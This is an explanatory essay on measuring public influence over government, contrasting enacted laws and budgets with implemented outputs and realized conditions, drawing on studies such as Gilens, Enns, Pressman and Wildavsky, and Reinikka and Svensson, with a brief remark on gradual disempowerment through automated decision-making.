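# Enacted policies or actual conditions: what a measure of human influence should be taken on

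## What can an influence measure be taken on?

Political scientists have long tried to find out how much influence the public has over its government. To measure it, a researcher has to choose an *outcome variable*, which is something the public might affect, such as the laws a parliament passes, the money an agency spends, or the number of people who live in poverty. The researcher then checks whether the outcome variable changes when people's preferences do. *Influence* is how much the outcome variable would change if people's preferences, or their power to express them, changed.

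The second half of that definition covers cases such as an extension of the vote, where preferences stay the same but more people gain the means to press them. The word "would" also matters, because no researcher can observe the same country twice, once with its people's actual preferences and once with different ones. A figure for influence is therefore an estimate, usually built from comparisons between places or years. Theorists of power face the same difficulty. Brian Barry, quoted in *Power and Luck* (2012), called power "an inherently counterfactual notion".

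### Influence and congruence

Suppose two towns each have a library that opens 40 hours a week, which is exactly what the residents of both want. In the first town, the council resets the hours every year after asking residents. In the second, the founder's will fixed the hours a century ago and nobody has the authority to change them. If the residents of both towns come to want 50 hours, only the first library will open longer. A survey taken before their wishes changed would have found that the hours matched those wishes perfectly in both towns, even though only the first town's residents had any influence over the hours.

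Such a match is called *congruence*, whatever its cause. *Responsiveness* means that when preferences change, the outcome variable then changes in the same direction, and it is the usual evidence for influence. The political scientist Powell (2004) applies the distinction to whole states. A benevolent dictator may do what people want, but the country is still not a representative democracy, because it lacks institutions that reliably connect what people want to what the government does.

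Responsiveness can also exist without congruence. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, estimated the minimum wage that residents of each US state wanted and compared it with the minimum in force there. States whose residents wanted a higher minimum tended to have one. But in every state the actual minimum was lower than residents wanted, by about two dollars on average. The gap was much smaller in states where citizens can vote on laws directly.

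### From a preference to a condition

A researcher can measure influence at any of the steps between a person's wish and a change in someone's life. *The Quality of Democracy* (2004), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a chain that links citizens' preferences to their electoral choices, then to the selection of policymakers, and then to policymaking, and it warns that any of these links can fail. A researcher deciding what to measure can treat the electoral links as one, but has to extend the chain past policymaking to what happens afterwards.

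The path from what people want to the conditions they live in has four points. The first is people's preferences. The second is the *enacted policy*, a formal act of government such as a law, a regulation or an appropriation (a legislature's authorization to spend money). The third is the *implemented output*, which is what agencies do under that policy. The fourth is the *realized condition*, the state of the world that lawmakers hope to change, such as health, income or pollution. For a cash benefit for jobseekers, the four points are people's views on the benefit, the law that creates it, the payments agencies make, and jobseekers' incomes.

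| Point in the chain | In the case of the benefit | What a researcher could record |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | What people think jobseekers should get | Survey answers on the right weekly rate; the share of people who want more spending |
| Enacted policy | The benefit law and the budget for it | The legal rate; the rules on who qualifies; the sum in the appropriation |
| Implemented output | The work of the benefits agency | Claims granted and refused; days to a first payment; penalties; total payments |
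| Realized condition | How jobless people live | Which of them have the money; their incomes; the share in poverty or behind on rent |

The last two rows can look alike, but the agency's records show how many people it paid, while a household survey shows which jobless people have the money. The survey also includes people who never applied and so don't appear in the agency's records.

An invented example shows how much a result can depend on the choice of row. Suppose the average person used to want a weekly benefit of $300 and now wants $320. Parliament raises the legal rate by $15, but the agency has begun to impose more penalties for missed appointments, so the average claimant gets only $12 more. Half of all jobless people receive the benefit, since the rest do not qualify or never apply, so the average income of all jobless people rises by $6 if nothing else changes. A researcher who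 took the legal rate as the outcome variable would report that it moved by 75 cents for each dollar of change in what people wanted. The figure would be 60 cents for payments and 30 cents for incomes. All three figures are correct, because each relates the same change in opinion to a different outcome.

*Pass-through* is the share of a change in decisions that reaches implemented outputs or realized conditions. In this example, $12 of the $15 change reached claimants' payments, a pass-through of 80 percent, and $6 reached the average income of jobless people, a pass-through of 40 percent.

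### Outputs, outcomes and conditions

Political science has distinguished what governments do from the results since at least the 1960s. The distinction owes much to David Easton, whose book *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* was, according to *Introduction to the Policy Process* (2020), among the first to describe politics as a system that turns inputs into outputs. Easton's inputs were demands and support from the surrounding society, and his outputs were only the decisions and actions of those in authority, so the effects of a strike, for instance, did not count. Anckar's *Persistens och nonpersistens som systemanalytiska nyckelbegrepp*, a Swedish-language critique of Easton's theory, quotes the image he used to separate outputs from outcomes. An output is "the stone tossed into the pond and its first splash", while the outcomes are the "widening and vanishing pattern of concentric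 ripples".

Easton's term "output" covers two points of the four-point chain because it includes both decisions and actions. Later textbooks kept this broad usage. Birkland, for example, counts laws and regulations as outputs, along with the services that governments deliver under them, such as monitoring pollution or securing airplanes. The broad usage is fine for many purposes, but a study of influence needs to separate decisions from actions, because an agency can pay late or refuse people it ought to pay even when the law sets exactly the payment the public wants.

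The word "outcome" is more ambiguous. In statistics, an outcome variable can be anything a researcher is trying to explain, including a law, but in Easton's sense a law is never an outcome. Published work mixes the two senses. Simonovits and colleagues, for example, call minimum wages "policy outcomes", although minimum wages are decisions. A reader therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether the claim that "outcomes follow public opinion" is about statutes or people's lives. The term "realized condition" avoids this ambiguity because it refers only to people's lives.

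Conditions also differ slightly in substance from what Easton calls outcomes. An outcome in his sense is by definition a consequence of an output, while a condition is the state of the world, whatever caused it. The poverty rate among jobless people, for example, is a condition that reflects rents, wages and family help as well as the benefit law. Only the part of it that the law produced would be an outcome in Easton's sense, and researchers have to estimate that part because no statistical office publishes it.

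### Responsiveness as an equation

Christopher Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026), sets out the relation between opinion and policy as a straight line, in a form he takes from an earlier political scientist, Christopher Achen:

policy = a + B × preferred policy + error

"Preferred policy" is the level that the public wants, usually the level preferred by the median citizen, who has half the population on either side. The data can come from different countries, states or cities at one time, from different areas of policy, or from one government over many years.

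B is the slope, the amount by which policy differs when the preferred policy differs by one unit. If B is zero, policy is unrelated to what people want. If B is 1, each extra dollar the public wants goes with an extra dollar in the actual policy. If B is between 0 and 1, policy differs in the direction the public wants, but by too little. If B is above 1, governments overshoot, making policy too liberal in liberal places and too conservative in conservative ones.

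The intercept, a, shifts policy up or down for everyone. When B is 1, an a of minus $25 means that benefits everywhere are $25 lower than the public wants, apart from the error. When B is not 1, a and B have to be read together. If a is $100 and B is 0.6, then, ignoring the error, a public that wants a benefit of $200 gets $220, one that wants $250 gets $250, and one that wants $300 gets $280. Policy is congruent with opinion in the middle case, but it is no more sensitive to opinion there than in the other two.

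The error covers every other influence on policy, such as the party in power, interest groups, courts and the state of the budget. If it is large, policy in individual places can be far from what people there want, even when a = 0 and B = 1. Perfect representation, in Wlezien's terms, needs a = 0, B = 1 and no error. Even that would please only the median citizen, and where opinion is widely spread, many people would still dislike the result.

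B can be read as influence only if two conditions hold. The first is that preferences affect policy. The two may move together because both react to the same event, as when a recession makes voters more generous and also gives ministers their own reasons to raise benefits. Politicians may also lead opinion instead of following it. Wlezien accepts that observational data can show only a statistical relationship, though he finds the case for influence more persuasive when opinion changes before policy. The second condition is that policy and preferences are measured on the same scale, which a researcher needs in order to compare B with 1 or say anything about congruence. Surveys seldom ask people how much policy they want. Someone who says they support a $12 minimum wage might prefer $15, or $10.

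### Putting a condition on the left

Nothing in the algebra requires a policy on the left side of the equation. A researcher could put the average income of jobless people there, or the infant death rate, and estimate a slope in the same way. To see what that slope would mean, write a second equation for how policy affects the condition:

condition = c + d × policy + other causes

Here d is the change in the condition for each unit of change in policy. In the invented example it was 0.4, because $15 on the legal rate added $6 to average income. Replacing "policy" with the right side of the first equation gives:

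condition = (c + d × a) + (d × B) × preferred policy + (d × error + other causes)

The slope on preferences is now d × B, the responsiveness of lawmakers multiplied by the effect of their laws. With d at 0.4 and B at 0.75, it is 0.3, the 30 cents found earlier. A parliament half as responsive whose laws had twice the effect would produce the same slope. So a low slope on a condition doesn't by itself show whether politicians ignore the public or listen but pass laws that do little.

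The benchmark of 1 also no longer applies. Even if parliament had raised the rate by the full $20 and the agency had paid all of it, average income would have risen by only $10, because half of jobless people do not receive the benefit. If the outcome were infant deaths, the slope would be measured in deaths per dollar, and a value of 1 would have no special meaning.

The error term also grows, by an amount that depends on the subject. Wlezien contrasts access to abortion, which governments mostly control, with economic growth, where other causes usually have much larger effects than policy. For abortion access, a measure taken on conditions may be close to one taken on decisions. For economic growth, a researcher could need a great deal of data to find any effect of preferences, even in a country whose parliament followed opinion closely.

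Preferences can also affect a condition without going through the law. For instance, people who come to care more about hardship may give more to food banks. The slope then includes those routes as well as d × B. Conditions affect preferences in turn, as in Easton's model, where the effects of outputs return to the system as new demands. If hardship among jobless people makes the public want higher benefits, opinion may be most generous in the years when jobless people are poorest. A simple comparison over time would then give a negative slope even if the public had real influence over jobless people's incomes.

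These are good reasons for caution, and they help explain why most research on representation has used decisions, typically laws. But decisions are often only a means. Many people who favour a higher benefit presumably want fewer families in hardship, and Wlezien allows that the public may care less about policies than about their results. He also cites work by Susan Stokes on how politicians may decline to adopt a policy that people ask for because they expect it to produce results that people do not want. Such a government is unresponsive if measured on decisions, but if its forecast is right, it may be doing what the public would wish when measured on conditions. Whether the forecast is right cannot be determined from a record of laws.

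The important possibility for AI is that B stays high while d falls. People could keep voting, and parliament could keep passing laws that closely follow public opinion, while software decides what happens to people. In Australia, for example, an automated system unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their institutions in small steps as AI takes over the work, describe a similar possibility for whole societies. A measure taken only on laws would not detect this loss of influence.

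## How is influence measured on laws and budgets?

Much research on representation compares public opinion with the positions politicians take, such as legislators' votes. A growing number of studies compare it with enacted policy instead, and many of them follow a procedure that the American political scientist Martin Gilens used in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012). Gilens concluded that when people with low, middle and high incomes disagree, the US government responds to those with high incomes and hardly at all to the others. Political scientists still dispute this conclusion.

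### From a survey question to a slope

Gilens first collected 1,863 opinion poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. One from 1995 was about giving the president a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill.

Gilens then estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He based these estimates on the answers from each income bracket in a poll, because the brackets differ from one poll to the next. People at the 90th percentile are not very rich, though researchers often call the three groups the poor, the middle and the rich. Enns (2026) notes in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield,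 California, might earn together. Gilens's data therefore cannot show how much influence billionaires have.

For each question, Gilens recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years of the poll. He dropped 84 changes that it adopted only in part. The government adopted about a third of the remaining 1,779.

Finally, he used a regression to estimate how much the chance of adoption rises with support within a group. The slope plays the same role as B in Wlezien's equation, but respondents in these polls said only whether they favoured a change, so a slope of 1 does not mean that people get an extra dollar of policy for each extra dollar they want.

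Across all 1,779 issues, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich. These figures are hard to interpret because the groups want such similar things. Support among the rich correlates at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support among the middle, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even if lawmakers listened only to the rich, their laws would usually seem to follow the wishes of the poor too.

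To address this problem, Gilens repeated the analysis using only issues on which support in two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the comparison between the rich and the poor, 723 issues remained. The slope for the rich was 0.46, but the slope for the poor fell to 0.02. As support among the rich rose from 10 to 90 percent, the predicted chance of adoption rose from about one in seven to more than half. The same rise in support among the poor left the chance at about a third.

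Gilens and Page later analyzed the influence of average citizens, economic elites and organized interest groups together in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

### When the rich and the middle disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same 1,779 issues to examine how often majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed. They counted a group as favouring a change if more than half of it did. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 issues, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich favoured the change 107 times and the middle favoured it 78 times.

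A group wins such a dispute if the government adopts a change the group favours or doesn't adopt one it opposes. By this count the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a 53 to 47 percent split that could easily be due to chance. The rich had a larger advantage in getting changes adopted. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle opposed, and 26 percent of those that the middle favoured and the rich opposed.

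The poor did worse. The government adopted 19 percent of the changes that only they, of the three groups, favoured. It adopted 24 percent of the changes that all three opposed, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Even when all three were in favour, only 40 percent of changes passed.

Wlezien points out that an even split of wins between the rich and the middle is still far from what median voter theory predicts, because if the middle were driving policy, the rich would never win a dispute with it. Counting majorities also throws away information, because it treats 51 percent support the same as 90 percent. Among changes that majorities of both groups favoured, the government adopted 44 percent of those with more support from the rich and 35 percent of those with more support from the middle.

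Branham and colleagues suggest that such differences in enthusiasm account for much of what Gilens and Page found. They think disagreements between majorities matter more, since the groups otherwise want the same decision. But a shift from 55 to 75 percent support is also a change in preferences, so the 1,594 issues on which majorities agree are still evidence about influence. Branham and colleagues also ran regressions on the 185 disputed issues and could not tell whether either group's preferences made any difference, so those issues alone cannot settle the question.

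### Two explanations for the same laws

Enns argues that Gilens's decision to keep only the issues with a gap in support distorted his result. To see how, suppose there are only four kinds of issue, with many proposals of each kind:

| Group that likes the change more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share of proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 40% |
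| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among the issues that the rich like more, adoption rises from 30 to 40 percent as support among the poor rises. Among the issues that the poor like more, it rises from 20 to 30 percent. When all four rows are combined, the rise disappears, and the government adopts an average of 30 percent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favour. This happens because the issues that the poor like less pass more easily. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*: a trend that is present within each group of cases vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

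The numbers in this table exactly fit two quite different governments. One ignores the poor, and its chance of adopting a change rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of support among the rich. The other gives both groups equal weight, and its chance of adopting a change rises by 2.5 points for every 10 points of support in either group, but changes that the rich like more than the poor do get an extra 10 points for some other reason, such as the backing of business lobbies.

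Enns tested whether this could have happened in Gilens's study. He created 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled the real one, including the head start, but in which the rich and the poor had equal influence. Applying Gilens's method to these datasets gave a typical slope of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had found. When Enns allowed for a head start in the real data, the slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

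The method also gives odd results for other groups. Researchers who restricted Gilens's data to issues that divide men and women found that policy was unrelated to what women wanted, or even went against it. When Enns restricted the data to issues that divide the parties, he found no sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents. It is hard to believe that federal policy ignored all these people for two decades.

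None of this shows that the poor have as much influence as the rich. Enns also simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, and even with a method that corrects for the paradox, the slope for the poor was still 0.31. The preferences of the poor and the rich are so close, even on issues where there is a gap between them, that we cannot tell from the data whose preferences influence policy.

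The head start is also unexplained. Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that changes the poor favour more than the rich do face a harder political environment, which would include interest groups and politicians' own views. If so, the poor would get less of what they want even if lawmakers responded equally to both groups. But the head start doesn't always help the rich. In 1986, 17 percent of them favoured cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, compared with 6 percent of the poor. A head start for that proposal would have made the cut more likely, even though most of the rich opposed it.

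The influence of the public as a whole is easier to estimate than that of separate income groups. Enns compared the public's preferences with the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, which differ enough from public opinion for a regression to separate the two. On a common scale, the slope was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. Enacted policy in the United States therefore seems to follow public opinion to some degree, but this evidence cannot show how much influence each income group has. Studying poverty rates instead of laws would not solve that problem, because a researcher would still have to separate the same overlapping preferences.

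### Europe

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, applied a similar procedure to about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017, using surveys of about two million people. Their main results are based on whether each country had made the proposed change five years after the survey.

Persson and Sundell measured congruence by the share of a group that got the outcome it favoured. If 60 percent of the poor favour a change, the poor score 60 if the government makes it and 40 if it does not. The average score was 53.7 percent for the poorest fifth of people, 55.1 percent for the middle three-fifths and 57.1 percent for the richest fifth. The gap is small but persistent, with the rich scoring higher than the poor in 92 percent of years. They found no sign that the gap depended on economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or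 voter turnout.

They chose this measure over a count of majority wins because earlier work on the US data had found that such counts vary greatly depending on how disagreement is defined. In their own data, a majority of the poor got its way 40 percent of the time, a majority of the middle 51 percent and a majority of the rich 48 percent. The poor come last on both measures, but whether the rich or the middle come first depends on the measure.

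Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with influence. The poor supported change slightly more than the rich did, with average support of 51 percent compared with 48 percent. If governments are slow to change anything, the group that supports change less will get its way more often.

Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The Opinion-Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions*, recorded which policies were in force, not whether they had changed. They covered 20 issues in 31 European countries and found that policy matched the majority's view in two-thirds of cases. This design includes old laws that people are content with, which a study of proposed changes can easily miss. But it compares opinion and policy at the same moment, so some of the match may exist because people have come to support the policies they already have, as Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge.

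### Following opinion over time

The evidence that voters influence policy is stronger when opinion changes before policy, so some researchers follow the same governments for many years. A state may have had liberal voters and liberal laws for a century for reasons unrelated to responsiveness, but researchers who follow it over time can check whether its laws change after public opinion does.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw compared public opinion with policy in the American states from 1936 to 2014. According to O'Connell's summary, *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014*, they found that changes in public opinion are associated with changes in state policy. They found little consistent evidence that term limits, campaign finance limits or direct votes on laws make states more responsive. O'Connell also notes that shifts in opinion may matter more for policy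 than which party voters put in power, which would mean that politicians adapt to the public while in office.

A researcher who looked only at whether elections change the party in power would miss people's influence on politicians already in office. The design still can't rule out that some outside event influenced public opinion first and lawmakers later.

### Which issues enter the sample

Gilens's procedure starts with issues that polling companies chose to ask about. A researcher could instead start with the issues on the national legislature's agenda and look for polls about them. Barabas (2016) revisited published work and found that patterns of responsiveness differ depending on which approach a study uses.

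Responsiveness can be thought of as a fraction, the number of decisions that followed public opinion divided by the number that could have followed it. Polls tend to cover prominent disputes, where politicians may be especially careful about opinion. Legislatures also decide many matters on which nobody has polled the public, and pollsters often don't ask about concrete policy options. Barabas warns that democratic responsiveness could change without researchers noticing, because they lack the data for the denominator.

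### Appropriations and actual spending

Researchers can compare budgets from year to year to see how far policy moved, which a yes-or-no record of a law's adoption cannot show. But they have to choose which amount to compare. After the legislature makes an appropriation, the agency commits the money, for example by signing a contract, and the actual payments, or *outlays*, may follow years later.

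Appropriations are a better measure than outlays of what a legislature decided. Outlays in a given year may come from several years of appropriations, and they can change without anyone making a decision. In a recession, for instance, spending on unemployment benefits rises because more people claim them. If the recession has also made the public more generous, a researcher who used outlays might mistake the increase for a response to public opinion. Outlays better measure what the government did with the money, and in the four-point chain they are an implemented output. Wlezien observes that decisions and outputs often differ considerably, even when it seems they should not.

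In the United States in 2025, spending differed from what Congress had appropriated partly because the executive branch withheld some of the money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and hold the money back for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president has to release the money. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Department of Transportation had no authority under the act to withhold money for electric-vehicle chargers. The department had stopped approving states' plans while it rewrote its guidance.

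In a second dispute, the president asked Congress in August 2025 to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The end of the fiscal year was so close that the permission to spend the money would expire before the 45 days were over. A federal court had ordered the administration to commit the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient case, at that early stage, that the act barred the private groups' lawsuit, but said this was not a final ruling on the merits.

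A study that used appropriations would count this money as part of US policy, while one that used outlays would not. The gap between the two figures need not mean that the public lost influence, because voters also elect the president, and they may want less of a programme than Congress funded. To find out whether the public lost influence, a researcher would need to compare public opinion with both figures.

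### Why researchers use decisions, and what they miss

Enacted policy is useful mainly because a law has a date. Gilens could take a poll from one year and look at what the government did in the next four, which makes it less likely that the law had shaped the opinion. It is also usually clear who made the decision, and often how each legislator voted. Pollsters also ask about decisions that laws make, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, while few ask what the infant death rate should be. Laws also have fewer other causes than conditions do, since a drought or a fall in export prices can lower people's incomes directly, but someone has to decide to pass a law.

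One weakness is that a law can be mostly symbolic. If a parliament declares a right to housing but provides no money for it, a study of decisions will record that the public got what it wanted. When law and practice differed, Persson and Sundell's coders went by the law. That is a reasonable way to measure decisions, but their results would be the same if officials had ignored every one of those laws.

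Legislatures also put many measures into one bill. In *Muddled Majority*, Bartels describes how supporters of President George W. Bush's tax cuts outnumbered opponents, often by two to one or more, though most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts that gave less to people with high incomes. A researcher who recorded only that people wanted a tax cut and got one would count this as a success for public opinion. The public may have influenced the decision to cut taxes but had little influence over who received the cuts.

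A record of new laws misses matters that never come to a decision. If a legislature leaves the minimum wage at the same dollar figure while prices rise, the wage buys less each year even though no new law has passed. This is called policy drift. The record also misses proposals that legislators dropped because a powerful group opposed them, unless a pollster happened to ask about them.

Yglesias, in *Holding Politicians Accountable*, objects to this whole approach. Survey evidence of this kind had put responsiveness at its highest in 2001–2004, during Bush's first term, and at its lowest in the mid-1960s, when Congress created the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. Yglesias considers the first period a failure of policymaking and the second a lasting gain for working- and middle-class Americans. He argues that if the measure ranks the first period above the second, responsiveness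 to polls cannot be very important. That goes too far, since people can have influence and use it badly. But he is right that a high score on this measure doesn't show that people's lives improved. A researcher who wants to know that has to look at actual conditions as well as laws.

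## Why do laws and budgets fail to become results?

A law can fail to improve anyone's life because officials don't carry it out, or because they do and it doesn't work. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), a paper on organizations, uses *policy–practice decoupling* for rules that an organization adopts but doesn't follow, and *means–ends decoupling* for rules that it follows to little effect.

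Both failures reduce pass-through. In the invented jobseekers' benefit example, 80 percent of the rise in the legal rate reached claimants' payments, and half of that reached the average income of jobless people. The first share falls when officials don't follow the law, and the second falls when a policy reaches few people or does little for those it reaches.

Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a rule without achieving its purpose, has become more common. Audits and reporting duties make rules harder to ignore, but an organization can pass an audit without producing results. If Bromley and Powell are right, checking whether agencies do what the law requires will catch a shrinking share of failures.

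### Many agreements for one project

In 1965 the US Congress created a public works programme to bring jobs to places with high unemployment. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), which ran it, chose Oakland, California, for a concentrated effort, with $23 million available in 1966 and a goal of 3,000 jobs. In one project, the Port of Oakland would build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways. The airline would then hire long-term unemployed local people, most of them from racial minorities.

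*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) traces what happened next. The airline objected to any contract that would let the EDA reclaim its money if too few people got jobs. A plan to train workers needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state department, and after nearly two years one of the federal departments vetoed it. When the Port asked for almost $5 million more to cover rising costs, the EDA used the request to press for firmer promises on hiring, and eventually turned it down. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans date from mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress acted. By this account, the effort produced fewer than 100 jobs, and few of them went to the long-term unemployed.

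*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) points out that the project had money, willing local partners and little apparent conflict. It still failed, because too many people had to agree too many times. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character".

They expressed this as a calculation. If a project needs n agreements, each agreement has a probability p, and none of them affects the others, then:

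chance that the project succeeds = p × p × p ... (n times) = pⁿ

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, the chance of getting all 70 would be 0.99 to the 70th power, or about 49 percent. With less favourable odds, success is very unlikely:

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements at which success becomes less likely than failure |
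|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 4 |

Many federal programmes work, which is surprising on these figures, so Bowen (1982) questioned the assumptions behind them. An official who is refused can ask again. If each request has a 90 percent chance of success and an official can make it up to three times, the chance of getting each agreement rises to 99.9 percent, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 1 in 1,600 to 93 percent. Agreements also depend on one another, because people are more willing to join a project that others have already joined. Bowen suggests that officials can use this to start a bandwagon, and can also package several approvals together. If an official bundled the 70 approvals into seven packages, each with a 90 percent chance of being approved, the project would have a 48 percent chance of success.

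But persistence takes time. If each request has a 90 percent chance of success, an official who keeps asking will need about 78 requests on average to get 70 agreements. If each request takes a month and can't start until the previous one is answered, the project will take about six and a half years, by which time the public may want something else.

The numbers should not be taken as estimates of how often policies fail. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and argued that the model fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that organizations may need to depend on one another for a policy to succeed, whereas multiplying the probabilities assumes that they act independently.

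Even the result in Oakland is disputed. Miernyk (1977) reports in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects there by the end of 1972. Oakland's mayor credited a new port terminal and industrial park with over 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. Miernyk thought the dispute was hard to settle because the regular employment statistics covered five counties. The city's own unemployment rates don't settle it either, because from 1966 to 1970 the rate rose from 6.6 to 7.8 percent for men but fell from 10.8 to 8 percent for women.

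A study of enacted policy would miss all of these problems. Congress approved the programme and the money, so the study would record that the government had acted on unemployment, whether the projects created 100 jobs or 5,000. A study of actual spending would at least show the delay.

### Officials who decide case by case

Even after every organization has agreed to a policy, someone has to apply it to individual people. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers do this, and the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats in his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that their combined decisions are the policy the public actually receives.

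These workers have discretion because no rule can cover every case and managers can't watch every classroom or interview. They also have too little time for the number of people they serve, and better service tends to attract more people. So they develop routines to get through the work. They may make people wait, sort them quickly into types, or concentrate on those most likely to do well.

Lipsky had seen this in an earlier study with Richard Weatherley (1977) of a Massachusetts special education law. From 1974, the law required schools to have a team assess each child who might need extra help, involve the parents, and write a plan for that child. Schools suddenly had far more assessments than their staff had time to do. Weatherley and Lipsky found that staff put off some assessments and rushed others. Teachers were quicker to refer children who disrupted lessons, and the teams tended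 to recommend help that the school already offered, whatever the child needed. This happened even though many of the staff supported the law and worked hard to comply with it.

A measure of enacted policy would miss this entirely, because the text of the law did not change. A simple measure of outputs could also miss much of it. For example, a count of completed plans would show schools complying, even though a hurried plan that fits the school's existing timetable is not what the law was meant to produce.

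Discretion in enforcing a law can also bring results closer to what the public wants than the law's text would. In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 made helping someone end their life a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. In 2010 the Director of Public Prosecutions published guidance that made a prosecution less likely if the helper had acted wholly out of compassion and the person who died had made a settled, informed decision. Polls at the time found that most people did not want the courts to punish relatives who helped a terminally ill person die. A researcher who relied on the statute would have recorded a gap between law and opinion that prosecutors had already partly closed.

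A departure from the law may not be a loss of public influence. A welfare worker who overlooks a missed deadline because the claimant was in hospital is probably doing what most voters would want, and automating the decision could remove that discretion. But the worker could also overlook deadlines only for claimants she likes. To tell whether discretion increases or reduces the public's influence, a researcher has to compare public opinion with what officials do, as well as with what the law requires.

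### Money that never arrives

In the early 1990s, Uganda's central government gave primary schools a grant for each pupil to cover costs other than wages. The money went first to district governments, which had to pass it on. In *Local Capture* (2004), Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson tracked how much of it reached the schools. They surveyed 250 government primary schools in 18 of the country's 39 districts and compared the schools' records with the central government's payments for them.

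From 1991 to 1995, schools received on average 13 percent of the money due to them, and most received nothing. Reinikka and Svensson concluded that local officials and politicians had captured most of the money. If they had captured the same share of an increase in the grant, schools would have received 13 percent of the increase.

A measure based on the budget would not show this loss. Neither would a measure based on central government outlays, because the central government did pay the districts. A researcher who followed the usual advice to check spending as well as appropriations could still conclude that the money had gone to education. Whether an implemented output is informative depends on how close to the recipient researchers record it.

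School funding losses in Uganda were also unequal. The budget entitled every school to the same amount per pupil, but actual spending favoured richer places because schools in better-off communities managed to claim a larger share of what the government owed them. The debate about whether lawmakers listen more to the rich concerns inequality in decisions, but a good deal of this inequality appeared only after the decision, when schools bargained with district officials.

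The government responded by publishing the transfers to each district in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could find out what their schools should have received. In a later paper, *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (2005), Reinikka and Svensson reported that the captured share fell from 80 percent in 1995 to less than 20 percent in 2001. It fell further for schools near a newspaper outlet, which suggests that the publicity helped. But Paul Hubbard (2007) points out that Uganda was also reforming its school system and public finances during those years, so publicity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Whatever prompted it, the improvement came from a change in how officials handled the money, and a study that looked only at the size of the grant in the budget would have missed both this change and the original loss.

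### More policies than agencies can carry out

In Uganda, officials kept money they should have passed on. Honest and competent officials can also fail if legislators give them more work than they have time for. *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) argues that democracies create this problem by responding to the public. Voters and interest groups ask for cleaner rivers or better childcare, and governments respond with new laws and programmes. Governments seldom repeal old ones, so the total keeps growing, often faster than the staff and money needed to carry them out. Backlogs grow, and officials start to choose which rules to enforce.

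Adam and colleagues call this a trap because a government that stops responding to demands loses legitimacy immediately, while one that keeps responding loses it slowly as its policies stop working. According to them, the overload has appeared in administration and in public debate, where such complicated policies are hard to discuss. Some political scientists in the 1970s had a different, well-known worry, that growing demands would leave governments unable to make decisions, but governments have kept making them at a remarkable rate.

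Suppose an environmental inspectorate has enough staff for 1,000 inspections a year and enforces ten rules with 100 inspections each. The public asks for ten more rules, and parliament passes all of them but hires no more inspectors. Each rule now gets 50 inspections. A study of enacted policy would record ten successes for the public, although the total number of inspections has not changed and enforcement of the older rules has halved. By this measure, parliament would look more responsive with every law that added to the overload.

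Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach (2020) point out in *Balancing Trade-Offs between Policy Responsiveness and Effectiveness* that the ministries that draft policies benefit from appearing responsive, while the work accumulates at the agencies that have to apply them. In *Sustaining statehood* (2020), they add that politicians have little to gain from repealing policies or expanding the administration.

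Evidence from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, suggests that environmental policies have performed worse because their number has grown faster than the resources for carrying them out. Comparisons between countries can't completely rule out other explanations, since a government that underfunds its environmental agencies may neglect the environment in other ways too.

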